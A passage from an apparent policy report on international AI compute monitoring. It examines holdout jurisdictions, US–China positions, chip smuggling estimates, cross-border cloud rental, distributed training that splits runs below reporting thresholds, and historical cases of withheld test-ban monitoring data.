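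Monitors would be worst off if China and Malaysia both refused to take part. If China refused but Malaysia and Indonesia took part, monitors could still see much of the compute that Chinese companies rent abroad, including perhaps a third of the compute those companies can use for frontier training. If China took part but Malaysia refused, the Chinese government could still ask its own companies what they were doing in Johor.

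Malaysia is the clearest example of the second kind of holdout, a jurisdiction whose data centers mainly serve foreigners. Sites in Johor and Batam with likely Chinese tenants added about 0.7 million H100-equivalents between January and October 2026, by ChinaTalk's count. DayOne, which runs the two largest Johor sites, gets 69% of its revenue from one customer, which ChinaTalk believes is ByteDance. ByteDance and Alibaba also applied for 1.12 million H200 chips for their own data centers in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, which could have made the total much larger, but the Commerce Department returned the applications without a decision.

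Malaysia could not easily use these chips for a project of its own, because they serve customers who would object and the operators need further shipments from abroad. As a holdout, it would mostly be shielding other people's work from monitoring. A country's refusal would cause less trouble where the operators' home state participates and can make them report. Richardson and colleagues found 26 countries in which American companies accounted for all the investment value with a known operator, and eight in which Chinese companies did. Johor is a harder case because most of the operators there are not the large American cloud companies, and the likely users are Chinese.

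The third kind of jurisdiction has few chips now but enough power and capital to acquire many. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) are the clearest examples. Experts told Transformer, a publication about AI, that Gulf states can build power plants quickly, face fewer permitting obstacles than the United States and have plenty of money to invest. In November 2025, the Commerce Department allowed HUMAIN of Saudi Arabia and G42 of the UAE to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, according to *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia* (Soliman, 2026). Epoch counts the similar GB200 as about 2.5 H100s in its cluster data. At that rate, one buyer with 35,000 chips would have nearly 90,000 H100-equivalents, enough for about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in six months. Even a jurisdiction with relatively few chips could therefore exceed a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP.

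Planned clusters are far larger. Epoch AI's 2025 list includes a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, which Epoch very roughly estimates could hold the equivalent of 20 million H100s by 2030. That would match the lower estimate above for the world's current stock. The list also includes 3 gigawatts in South Korea and 1 gigawatt each in India and France. Some of these projects may never reach their announced size. But a state that refuses monitoring while its stock is small could have a very large one by the end of the decade, which would leave a serious gap in an agreement that had initially ignored it.

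The Gulf states still depend on other countries for the chips, and American companies are to help operate the Abu Dhabi campus. This gives the United States influence while construction continues, but it would have less once the chips were installed, especially if a local company could run them alone.

### Where governments stand

No government with a large stock of chips has agreed to international compute monitoring. The United States and China have come closest to discussing it, but their talks so far do not include verification. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for reporting incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The channel could help if an AI system caused a cross-border accident, but it would not show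 either government how many chips the other had.

The two leaders met again on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, and that the two countries' competition over AI would not affect this agreement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Compute monitoring would not help much, because counting chips does not show who authorizes a strike.

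In Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the United States and China to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The next day, Trump announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails". WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) describes this as a new move for a president who had insisted that regulation would help China, and notes that he gave no details or date. The two statements are compatible if he objects mainly to multilateral rules and would accept a bilateral arrangement. That position would complicate a worldwide monitoring body, but the two states have about four-fifths of the world's AI compute and could cover much of it between themselves.

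The US government is also trying to keep computing at home. On 20 November, Trump threatened "a tremendous tax" on American companies that build AI data centers abroad, although he gave no details and had not yet told his own officials, according to AP's *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries*. Such a tax would put more chips under US territorial authority, but it could weaken US authority elsewhere because countries that still wanted data centers would turn to local or Chinese operators.

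China's public position is more favorable to cooperation but no more specific about inspection. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes a report by Xinhua, the state news agency, that Xi wants the two countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. After the September summit, the foreign ministry said the two sides would discuss AI risks and handle incidents through the new channel, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* None of this commits China to declaring its chips or admitting anyone to its data centers. China may find it easy to support safety in general while the United States is rejecting the rules that would test that support.

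Malaysia, Saudi Arabia and the UAE appear to have taken no public position on international compute monitoring. Their interest in American chips suggests they might accept conditions from a supplier. It is unclear whether they would accept the same conditions from an international body, which has no chips to offer.

### Reasons for refusing

Trump's opposition to global rules comes closest to a refusal on principle. If a government believes that outside limits on AI are wrong in themselves, cheaper or more discreet monitoring will not persuade it. But few refusals are likely to rest on principle alone. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that after the September summit, Trump also said that the United States was ahead by at least a year and that "you don't open it up to each other" when you are leading. This argument is about secrecy and advantage, and a government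 with this concern might accept equipment that reveals only whether a training run followed the rules, if it trusted the equipment.

Secrecy probably matters a lot to China too, since it discloses little about its clusters. A state that is behind has its own reason to hide its chip stock, because rivals could use an accurate count to judge how far behind it is and whether their export controls are working.

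Host states are more likely to object on grounds of sovereignty. According to Richardson and colleagues, India's data-center policy and the European Commission's AI plan both present domestic data centers as a way to protect national or European control. Such governments might welcome monitoring of foreign operators if their own officials carried it out, but reject the same checks by an American agency. They might also prefer an international body to a bilateral arrangement run from Washington.

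Cost has had little visible influence so far, perhaps because nobody has asked a government to pay for a monitoring system. For a host like Malaysia, the larger expense could be the business lost if tenants who value confidentiality moved to a country without inspectors.

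## How can computing move to places that are not monitored?

Computing can escape a monitoring regime in four ways, some of which don't require moving chips. An owner can ship existing chips to a holdout jurisdiction. A developer can rent chips across a border, which moves the work but not the chips. A company can build its next data center in a holdout jurisdiction. Or a developer can split one training run among several sites, so that no single site appears to have done a large amount of computing.

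| Route | Effect on the participants' chip inventory | What monitors would need to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Shipping existing chips | The register lists chips that have left the site | Where the missing chips went |
| Renting across a border | None | Who is using the chips, and for what |
| Building in a non-party | The register stays accurate but covers a smaller share of the world's chips | How many new chips the non-party has received |
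| Splitting one run | None | Which pieces of work belong together |

The effect of building data centers in a non-party is easy to underestimate because no participant loses any existing computing power. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Suppose the world's stock grows at the same rate, monitoring initially covers 90% of it, and holdouts receive 20% of the added computing power. After a year, coverage would fall only to 84%, but the unmonitored stock would quadruple.

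In the War on the Rocks article about the test-ban talks, Daley distinguishes between a clandestine cluster, which is a detection problem, and a run distributed across firms or jurisdictions, which is a problem of accounting and attribution. Satellite images or sales records might reveal a hidden cluster. They are little help with a divided run, because the monitors may already know about every site involved without knowing that the work at those sites is part of one project.

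Suppose the training threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP and a developer divides a run of that size equally among five data centers. Each performs 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is below the threshold, and each can report its work truthfully. Monitors catch the run only if they add up the five records and can tell that the same developer was behind all of them. If two of the data centers are in a holdout, the records that monitors can obtain add up to only 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the developer can claim that this was the whole run.

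Ansari compares this to structuring in finance, where money launderers break a large sum into deposits too small for the bank to report. A similar remedy would require a regime to count compute by developer or project and its members to share their records.

### Chip smuggling to China

The best-measured diversion of AI chips is the smuggling of Nvidia chips into China, which the United States has tried to prevent since it restricted exports of advanced chips in October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled in by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is roughly 3% of the world's AI compute at that time and a third of China's. The estimate excludes chips that Chinese customers rent abroad.

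Epoch AI approached the total from two directions, since a smuggled chip has to leave the legal supply chain and then reach a buyer in China:

- The diversion method starts with public allegations about chips that left the supply chain, taken from indictments and news investigations. They add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI discounts this for false or exaggerated claims, then scales it up for smuggling that nobody noticed. The median is 530,000 H100-equivalents.
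- The resale method multiplies the number of vendors in China's gray market by what each sells in a year. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 vendors, and between about 200 and 12,000 chips per vendor. It then adds an allowance for buyers who import chips without a vendor. The median is 700,000.

The combined estimate gives the diversion method more weight, because its cases come with specific quantities.

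The least certain input to the diversion method is the detection rate, the share of smuggling that has become public. Epoch AI uses a range of 10% to 80% with a median of 25%, although a note in the same report gives the upper end as 60%. Nobody has measured this rate, and Epoch AI based its estimate partly on how often tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%) are detected. If the public cases amount to 200,000 H100-equivalents that reached China, the total is 250,000 at a detection rate of 80% and 2 million at 10%.

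The evidence also depends heavily on two cases, which make up about nine-tenths of the alleged computing power. In one, US authorities arrested a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer and two colleagues in March 2026, according to BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling*. The three allegedly diverted servers worth $2.5 billion through intermediaries in Taiwan and Southeast Asia, and used false documents and dummy equipment to pass audits. According to Epoch AI, the indictment explicitly claims that only $510 million worth reached China, though other passages suggest at least half of the total did. If the allegation about dummy equipment is true, an inspector who only counted servers could have missed the diversion.

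The other case is Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. It imported at least 136,000 of Nvidia's graphics processors, the chips that run most AI models, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at its sites, leaving about 50,000, more than a third, missing. Some of the missing chips allegedly went to China, though Epoch AI's model allows for none having gone there. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, adds that Megaspeed's ownership is opaque and may involve ties to China.

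A chip registry would compare the number of chips delivered with the number on site. The same comparison in the Megaspeed case revealed a large gap, but it could not show where the chips had gone.

Trade records offer a rough check. Epoch AI found a $3.2 billion gap between Chinese and Malaysian records of server shipments, which would amount to about 180,000 H100-equivalents at the price per unit of computing power in the Super Micro case. Adding these to the 660,000 would be wrong, because the two figures may count some of the same servers, and some of the servers in the trade gap may not have been AI servers.

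Other estimates are similar but not independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, put the number for 2024 at 140,000 chips, with a range from 20,000 to 800,000. ChinaTalk later estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents in total, starting from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI took much of its resale method from CNAS. Part of the underlying evidence comes from three Chinese online marketplaces, where CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for restricted chips. The listings implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s, but CNAS called the data patchy and probably unreliable.

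Counting only documented shipments gives a far smaller total. C4ADS identified 50 shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025, worth a total of $13.4 million. It says this almost certainly understates the problem, because it counted only chips named in the records. A monitor that relied on such records alone might have concluded that hardly any chips were being diverted.

### Renting across a border

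Smuggling may no longer be the main way Chinese companies get access to foreign chips. According to ChinaTalk's November figures, they rent about 1.2 million H100-equivalents abroad, nearly twice Epoch AI's median estimate for all the chips smuggled by the end of 2025. A rental customer sends data and code to a distant data center and gets back a trained model. No chip crosses a border, so the rental does not appear in customs records or chip registries.

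*The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) describes several cases of Chinese companies gaining access to Nvidia chips through data centers or cloud providers abroad. INF Tech, a start-up in Shanghai, used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data center. Alibaba and ByteDance trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips elsewhere in Southeast Asia. Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200 chips. If each B200 is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, Tencent's deal alone would be enough for a training run of more than 10²⁶ FLOP in six months. INF Tech's chips would be enough to adapt a frontier model but, in Tan's view, are far too few to train a new one.

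When Tan wrote in May 2026, all this was legal under US law, even in data centers inside the United States. The Commerce Department's November rule has since restricted what chip suppliers can send to foreign data centers with large Chinese tenants. The Remote Access Security Act, which had passed the House of Representatives by May, would go further and treat remote access itself as an export.

Tan suggests that Chinese companies probably prefer data centers outside the United States because the US government can gather intelligence more easily inside the country. If so, these customers already choose where to compute partly based on who might be watching, even though their computing is legal in either place. The designers of an international monitoring regime should expect the same behavior from companies that only want to protect trade secrets.

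A customer can use a data center abroad without a fast connection by carrying the data there. Fortune (2025) reported in June that Malaysia was checking a Wall Street Journal story about Chinese engineers who had flown in with hard drives full of training data. They reportedly planned to train models on Nvidia chips in Malaysian data centers and take the results back to China. Network traffic between the two countries would reveal very little about such a project.

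A developer from a participating state can move computing out of a monitor's view by renting chips in a holdout, where the monitor can see neither the customer nor the work. When a developer from a holdout rents chips in a participating state, the chips are still monitored, so telemetry can reveal a large run even if the monitor doesn't know who the customer is. Export controls have mainly been intended to stop foreigners from using American chips, so the evidence from them is more about who the customers are than about unmonitored places.

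Cloud customers and their workloads can be difficult to identify. Tan notes that a customer can hide its ownership behind shell companies and spread its work among several clusters. Cloud companies could inspect what their customers run but generally say they do not, partly to protect privacy. ChinaTalk argues that the US government cannot know how China uses rented compute without a rule requiring cloud companies to identify their customers.

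Such a rule faces objections. Tan reports that the cloud companies would have to do most of the work of checking customers, which might push foreign data centers toward Chinese chips. American intelligence agencies might also lose a source of information about Chinese AI.

*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates very roughly that 9 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025 are available to rent. This is an upper limit on what all customers together could rent, and it doesn't show how much of that market would move to avoid monitoring.

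### Splitting a run among distant sites

Companies already train large models at more than one site. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes two ways of doing this. In distributed training, one organization coordinates the work across its sites, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5. In decentralized training, many contributors pool their chips without a central organization. A company or government that wanted to evade a threshold would more likely use distributed training, since it would control all the chips.

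The usual method gives each site a full copy of the model and a different share of the data. After every step, the sites exchange their proposed changes to the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. For a large model, this takes an enormous amount of bandwidth. A method called DiLoCo, developed at Google DeepMind, reduces the traffic by letting each site take many steps alone. Let θ be the parameters after the last exchange and θₘ the parameters at site m after H further steps. The site then sends only the difference, Δₘ = θ − θₘ. With M sites, the shared model is updated using the average difference:

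Δ = (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_M) / M

If H is 500, the sites communicate 500 times less often. In the original experiments, performance fell only slightly at that setting, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025).

Three recent demonstrations give an idea of the cost:

- NVIDIA trained a model with 340 billion parameters on about 3,000 chips, divided between two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart. Training ran at over 96% of the speed it reached in a single data center. This was the company's test of its own software.
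- Douillard (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo*, reports that Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States, over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Data centers can often get that much without new cables. In separate tests, models trained this way averaged 64.1% on a set of benchmarks, against 64.4% for conventional training.
- Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, trained a 72-billion-parameter model over ordinary internet connections. An average of 17 contributors took part at a time, most with only a handful of chips, and anyone could join. The chips worked for 20 minutes, then spent about 70 seconds exchanging updates, so they were busy 94.5% of the time.

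The older version of DiLoCo made every site wait for the slowest. Google's new version continues once a minimum number of sites have sent their updates, which would also help a developer with unreliable sites. In simulations with 2.4 million chips that sometimes failed, dividing the chips into eight groups kept 80% of capacity doing useful work, compared with 40% for a single group. But *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) says the team used only thousands of real chips.

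Keeping chips busy does not eliminate the efficiency loss, because a site that works alone for longer also benefits less from training at the other sites. Epoch AI reports that going from one site to eight reduces performance as much as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. By extrapolation, 10,000 sites would need about six times as many operations as one. A developer with eight sites would therefore need about 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to match a run of 10²⁶ FLOP at a single site, which puts the divided run further above the threshold, provided monitors can add up its parts.

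Lidin and colleagues describe the training of Covenant-72B as the largest collaborative run over globally distributed computers. The model has 72 billion parameters and was trained on 1.1 trillion tokens (pieces of text), which works out to about 5 × 10²³ FLOP by the standard estimate of six operations per parameter per token. It performed about as well as LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta released in 2023. Epoch AI estimates that the largest earlier runs of this kind used about a thousandth of the compute behind xAI's Grok 4, and Covenant-72B did not narrow that gap.

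Decentralized training runs have been growing about 20-fold a year, against 5-fold for frontier training. If both rates continued, decentralized runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI considers the technical obstacles surmountable but doubts that volunteers and small companies can gather enough chips this decade. That doubt offers a monitoring regime limited reassurance, because a government could order its companies to pool their chips without having to recruit anyone.

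At the other extreme, Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* models a run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, about a hundred times the size of Grok 4's. It would use 23 data centers, connected by 4,800 kilometers of dedicated fiber-optic cable, and draw 10 gigawatts. Splitting the work would add at most 5% to the training time and less than 1% to construction costs. But each site would need at least 300 megawatts, so the sites would be about as conspicuous as other large data centers.

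Splitting a run across large sites with dedicated cables is efficient, but those sites are relatively easy to find. Many small sites on ordinary connections are harder to notice, but nobody has shown publicly that they can train a frontier model. Google's split run did not require special cables, which is some evidence that ordinary connections could work, though the model was small.

The trend in training methods also makes it easier to split work between sites. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many attempts at a problem, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Distant computers can generate those attempts with a slightly outdated copy of the model. The decentralized project INTELLECT-2 used four times as much compute to generate attempts as to update the model. A developer could generate attempts in a holdout jurisdiction and update the model at home, where monitors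 would see only a fraction of the work.

Ansari cites a broader claim by the researcher Mueller, that AI compute is "just distributed computing" and that governing it would mean controlling all distributed computing. Ansari takes this claim seriously and says large training runs could stop being physically detectable within a decade. The evidence so far doesn't support Mueller's conclusion for frontier runs, which still need large numbers of advanced chips. The evidence is much stronger for runs around 10²⁴ FLOP, and an agreement with a threshold that low would probably be unenforceable against anyone willing to distribute the work.

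### What slows relocation

Renting is the fastest way to move computing, but only where a holdout already has spare chips. Tan says that customers have reserved much of Southeast Asia's new capacity under contracts of five to seven years. These contracts would slow new tenants from moving into an unmonitored data center. If a host country stopped cooperating with monitors, the contracts would also make it expensive for existing tenants to leave, so their work could become unmonitored without moving.

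Building a data center takes longer. In the United States, requests to connect more than 200 megawatts to the grid take over 55 months, according to Epoch AI. Developers can avoid this wait by generating their own power, as xAI and Meta have done with hundreds of megawatts, but Epoch AI knew of no planned AI data center with more than a gigawatt of such power. The delay may be much shorter in the Gulf, where power plants are built quickly.

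Even in the United States, the queue is a weaker barrier than it appears. By the ratio in Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt example, 200 megawatts would power about 74,000 modern chips, or some 185,000 H100-equivalents, enough for a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in six months. A developer who needed less computing power, or who split the work, could use smaller sites with shorter waits. Construction time would therefore give monitors years of warning about the largest projects, but perhaps not about a run just above a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP.

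Chip supply is probably the strongest limit. The Technical Governance Team at MIRI, a research institute that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, worries that participants could secretly collaborate with non-parties and move their research there, which it thinks would encourage covert programs and destroy trust among participants. Its main answer is that non-parties without chips cannot offer much. Besides TSMC and the American chip designers, MIRI points to a single Dutch company, ASML, which makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. If these companies' home countries took part and refused to supply non-parties, the non-parties' existing chips would gradually wear out or become obsolete.

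How easily computing can move to unmonitored places depends on which countries join the agreement. MIRI assumes that the United States, China and their main suppliers will take part, and it considers it vital to include every country with many chips. Under those conditions, large-scale secret relocation looks difficult, because a participant would have to send chips from its own monitored stock or divert new ones from the factory. But if a country like Malaysia stayed out with its data centers already running, a participant could rent computing there immediately, and stopping new chip shipments would take years to have much effect.

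A second weakness is that aging chips still work. With the world's stock growing 2.5-fold a year, a fixed pool of unmonitored chips would lose more than half its share of global compute in a year but could still complete the same training run. The falling share helps an agreement meant to keep participants ahead of everyone else, but it does not help enforce a ban on training above a fixed number of FLOP.

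Not all research needs many chips either. MIRI notes that few people know how to advance frontier AI, so even a small number who moved to a non-party could help it considerably. They could look for more efficient algorithms, which would reduce the number of chips a later project needed. MIRI's proposed agreement would bar participants' citizens and companies from assisting banned research anywhere, and would use interviews and auditors inside selected organizations to catch violations. Those measures might work against a company that broke the rules by itself, but they would work less well against a government that had sent the researchers abroad, since it would also control whom the auditors could meet.

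The claim that participants could move their research in secret is therefore most convincing for small, preliminary work and for larger projects where a holdout already has idle chips. It is least convincing for projects that need a new frontier-scale cluster, because the cluster would take years to build and need chips from the few companies a regime would watch most closely.

### Would a treaty leak as much as export controls?

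If 3% of today's estimated stock of 20 to 50 million H100-equivalents escaped a treaty's monitoring, 0.6 to 1.5 million would be unmonitored. One actor with all of them could complete a training run well above 10²⁷ FLOP in six months. But smugglers have sold to many buyers. One vendor told reporters that companies ordered 200 to 300 chips at a time, and other sellers had only dozens a month. Any one actor's share would therefore probably be much smaller than the total leak. The alleged Super Micro and Megaspeed diversions are reasons not to rely on this, because either would be large enough to matter if most of the chips had ended up with one owner.

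Leakage would probably be lower under a treaty than under export controls. Export controls have no registry that follows each chip after its sale, and Tan cites US government auditors who found that the agency responsible is already overstretched. Selling restricted chips is legal within China, so dealers can advertise them. If China joined a treaty, its police and customs officers would have a duty to stop the trade. Most smuggled chips also seem to go to businesses that want them for ordinary commercial work. A treaty that let those businesses buy chips and use them under monitoring would remove much of their reason to smuggle.

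The remaining violators might be more dangerous, however. A government that wanted chips for a secret project could use its own shipping companies and customs service, and might care little about the price. Epoch AI's detection rate, which it derived partly from fraud and tax evasion, would be a poor estimate of the chance of catching such an operation. Chinese companies have also been able to rent computing power legally instead of smuggling chips. A treaty that also ended unmonitored rental could increase demand for smuggled chips among anyone determined to avoid monitoring.

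Enforcement outside China has depended on the countries that the chips pass through. Fortune (2025) reported in March that the United States had asked Malaysia to track every shipment of Nvidia chips, and that Malaysia had formed a task force to tighten its rules. A treaty could oblige its members to meet such requests, but a transit country that didn't join could still decline, as Malaysia could have.

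Leakage also changes with policy. The Financial Times reported that smugglers brought over $1 billion worth of AI chips into China between April and July 2025, after the United States restricted the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. In January 2026, the Commerce Department began to consider sales of the more powerful H200. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that this could allow legal exports of up to a million chips, which should reduce the incentive to smuggle if the sales go ahead. A leakage rate measured under one set of rules therefore may not hold under another.

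The smuggling estimates are more useful for judging how accurate a treaty's first inventory would be. Owners of smuggled chips in China have reason to hide them, and the Chinese government may not know how many there are. Even if China joined in good faith, its initial declaration could be wrong by several hundred thousand H100-equivalents. Inspectors who later found undeclared chips would have to work out whether someone had moved them to evade the treaty or had bought them on the gray market years earlier.

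## What does it mean when a participant withholds monitoring data?

A site may stop sending telemetry because a sensor broke, because the operator is protecting a legitimate secret, or because it is hiding a forbidden training run. Outsiders faced a similar question when data from the nuclear test-ban monitoring network was interrupted in Iran from 2002 and in Russia in 2019, and they got no definite answer in either case.

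Data can be missing in several ways, which differ in how much monitors can recover later.

| Missing data | Typical case | What monitors can recover |
|---|---|---|
| Never sent | A site is on the register, but its equipment has never transmitted | Nothing, and they have no normal pattern for comparison |
| Sent late | The link fails and stored readings arrive afterwards | The whole record, if the equipment signed and dated each reading, though perhaps too late to stop a run |
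| Sent with selected gaps | Telemetry drops out for certain chips or certain hours | A partial record, in which the pattern of gaps is also evidence |
| Lost to a claimed fault | The operator reports a failure and has no stored copy | Only what repair records and other sources show |

Late, lost and deliberately withheld data can look identical on the first day. A monitor can confirm that data was late rather than lost only once the readings arrive, and an operator who never intends to send them can say for weeks that they are on the way.

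### Iran's seismic station

The Irish Times' *Iran denies breach of ban on nuclear testing* reports that Iran's nuclear-test monitoring station near Charan began working in December 2001 and stopped transmitting at the end of January. In April 2002, the head of the CTBTO, Wolfgang Hoffmann, said that Iran's parliament was asking whether Iran was legally obliged to send data. Three days later, Iran's representative in Vienna denied that anyone had decided to stop. He also said that Iran had always supplied data, so the two sides disagreed even about whether data were missing.

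The parliament's question was reasonable, since the treaty was not in force. Disarmament Diplomacy's *CTBTO Marks Fifth Anniversary* (2002) suggests that the question may also have been a reaction to the US decision in August 2001 to stop supporting the on-site inspection program. The same article mentions reports that China had stopped sending complete data out of anger at American arms-control policy. If those reports were right, a state can withhold data as a protest unrelated to what the station might record.

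A later head of CTBTO, Lassina Zerbo, gave a different account in The Forward's *Israel and Iran Experts Cooperate on Nuclear Test Panel*. He said the station had been inactive since 2006, when CTBTO upgraded its network and sanctions made it hard to bring equipment into Iran. The station may have resumed in between, in which case there were two interruptions with different causes. Financial Tribune's *Iran's nuclear activities not being monitored by CTBTO* reports that CTBTO requested satellite dishes and wireless equipment for its Iranian sites, which fits Zerbo's explanation.

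In a July 2016 interview, Zerbo was still asking Iran to resume transmission, and he called the station "certified" even though it was sending no data (Massoumi 2016, *The Power of Persistent Multilateral Diplomacy*). CTBTO certifies a station only once it sends reliable data, according to its *Six more IMS stations certified*, but a station can evidently keep that status after it stops. The share of facilities transmitting may therefore be lower than the 91% that CTBTO has certified. A compute-monitoring regime could avoid this ambiguity by publishing both the share of sites that have equipment and the share that reported in the past month.

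The CTBTO said in 2002 that stations outside Iran could monitor the country, and later data support this. More than 25 stations supplied data on two earthquakes of magnitude 4.0 and 4.2 that struck Iran in October 2024 (CTBTO, 2024). Both were about as strong as North Korea's first nuclear test.

### Russia's stations after the Nyonoksa accident

On 8 August 2019, an explosion near Nyonoksa, a military test site on Russia's White Sea coast, killed five nuclear specialists. The US State Department later said a nuclear reaction had occurred while Russia was recovering a nuclear-powered cruise missile from the seabed. Four international monitoring stations detected an event that coincided with the explosion, according to The Moscow Times' *4 Russian Nuclear Monitors 'Went Silent' Following Rocket Explosion* (2019).

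Russia then had seven working stations that sampled the air for radioactive traces. The two nearest the accident, at Dubna and Kirov, stopped transmitting on 10 August. According to Krzyzaniak's (2019) timeline, three more, at Bilibino, Peleduy and Zalesovo, stopped on 13 August. *Russian Weapons Accident Raises Nuclear Concerns* (Webb, 2019) also reports that only two of the seven were still transmitting that day, but *Russia says it doesn't have to share data on nuclear blast* (Finnegan, 2019) counts only four silent stations.

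The timing of the outages looked suspicious. The Moscow Times' *Some Russian Radiation Sensors Back Online After Rocket Explosion, Monitor Says* (2019) reports that the Dubna and Kirov stations went offline just before particles from the accident were likely to reach them. Zalesovo stopped on the day the plume reached it in a simulation. Russia's Defense Ministry ran both the weapons test and the stations, according to Meduza's *Russian officials have openly acknowledged the country's August 8 nuclear blast* (2019).

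Russian officials told the CTBTO that the stations had "communication and network issues". On 20 August, Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov argued that sending data was voluntary and that the CTBTO had no mandate to monitor weapons development. A CTBTO spokesperson agreed that data sharing was "not binding", partly because the treaty was not in force. Both Russian statements could be true, but a government's claim of a fault is less convincing when it also asserts a right to withhold the data.

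By then, Peleduy and Bilibino had resumed transmitting and were sending readings from the missing days, according to RFE/RL's *Silence At Russian Nuclear-Monitoring Stations Fuel Fears Over Extent Of Deadly Blast* (2019). Their detectors had apparently kept working while no data reached Vienna. This would happen whether a network had failed or someone had disconnected the stations. Zerbo publicly thanked the Russian operators for their cooperation, perhaps because he depended on them to restore the rest.

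Other sources filled part of the gap:

- Analysts at the Middlebury Institute used satellite images and ship-tracking data to identify a vessel that carried nuclear cargo, and concluded that Russia had been testing a nuclear-powered missile.
- Norway detected radioactive iodine near the Russian border but could not link it to the accident, because its stations detect iodine six to eight times a year anyway.
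- NORSAR, the Norwegian test-ban monitor, reported a second explosion two hours after the first. Four days later, it said that this might have been mining in Finland.
- Russia's own weather agency reported four radioactive isotopes on 26 August. They showed that nuclear fission had taken place.

According to The Fiji Times, the nuclear expert Jeffrey Lewis argued that the sensor network is too dense for one country to hide an event by withholding its data. He was right about the event, but its details were easier to hide, and the most informative measurements came from a Russian agency. Pollack (2019), in *The Odds of Simultaneous Multiple Independent Detector Failures*, suggests that Russia may have wanted to avoid alarm at home or to keep outsiders from working out the engine's design. He notes that the four isotopes reveal little beyond the fact of fission. If Russia wanted to keep the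 engine's design secret, withholding the data may have achieved that without concealing any violation of the test ban.

### Why a compliant state might withhold

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that monitoring under an arms-control deal has to reveal enough to make cheating risky, but not so much that the monitoring side gains a large military advantage. Inspectors who confirm that a base contains no banned weapons may also learn how to attack it. If the access needed to make cheating risky always gives the monitoring side such an advantage, no deal is possible.

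Coe and Vaynman's starkest case is Iraq, which obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections after the 1991 Gulf War even though it had nothing to hide, because it believed the United States would use the information to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Other governments never became confident that Iraq had ended its weapons programs, and Coe and Vaynman think this contributed to the 2003 war. By contrast, the interwar naval limits succeeded partly because governments could verify the number of large warships through espionage and didn't need inspections.

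Their model has one state that might secretly arm and another that tries to detect it. If the first state admits no inspectors, a deal can last only if:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here λ is the chance that secret arming succeeds in one period, and τ is the chance that the other side detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the total benefit of having a deal. G is how much better off the cheater would be if it became armed than if the other side caught and punished it. k is the cost of an attempt, and δ, slightly below 1, discounts future gains. The left side is the most the cheater can expect to lose when its cheating is discovered, and the right side is its expected gain.

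Suppose, for illustration, that λ is 0.1, S is 5, G is 30, k is 1 and δ is almost 1. The right side is about 2, so τ must be at least a third. If spies and satellites detect only 20% of attempts, the deal fails. Telemetry that raised detection to 50% would let it hold, provided the telemetry revealed nothing else of value. If it also showed the monitoring state where to strike, that state might do better by breaking the deal.

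Daley writes in War on the Rocks that AI telemetry could also reveal how quickly a state can mobilize its computing power, where its bottlenecks are, which data centers do national-security work and how a leading laboratory organizes its training. Even a series of summary reports could show how often a laboratory runs experiments. A rival could combine the reports with satellite images, hiring data and publications, and could store them until it had better tools for analyzing them.

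Daley adds that outage patterns may reveal how reliable a country's computing is. This gives an honest state a reason to be vague about a fault, because a rival could learn from an accurate explanation which component fails and how long repairs take. A vague explanation such as "network issues" is therefore weak evidence of guilt. Officials may also see the monitoring equipment itself as a threat. RFE/RL quotes an Iranian diplomat who called test-ban stations "dens of espionage", although they mainly record the ground, the air and the sea. A device attached to an AI chip would be closer to a country's secrets than those stations are.

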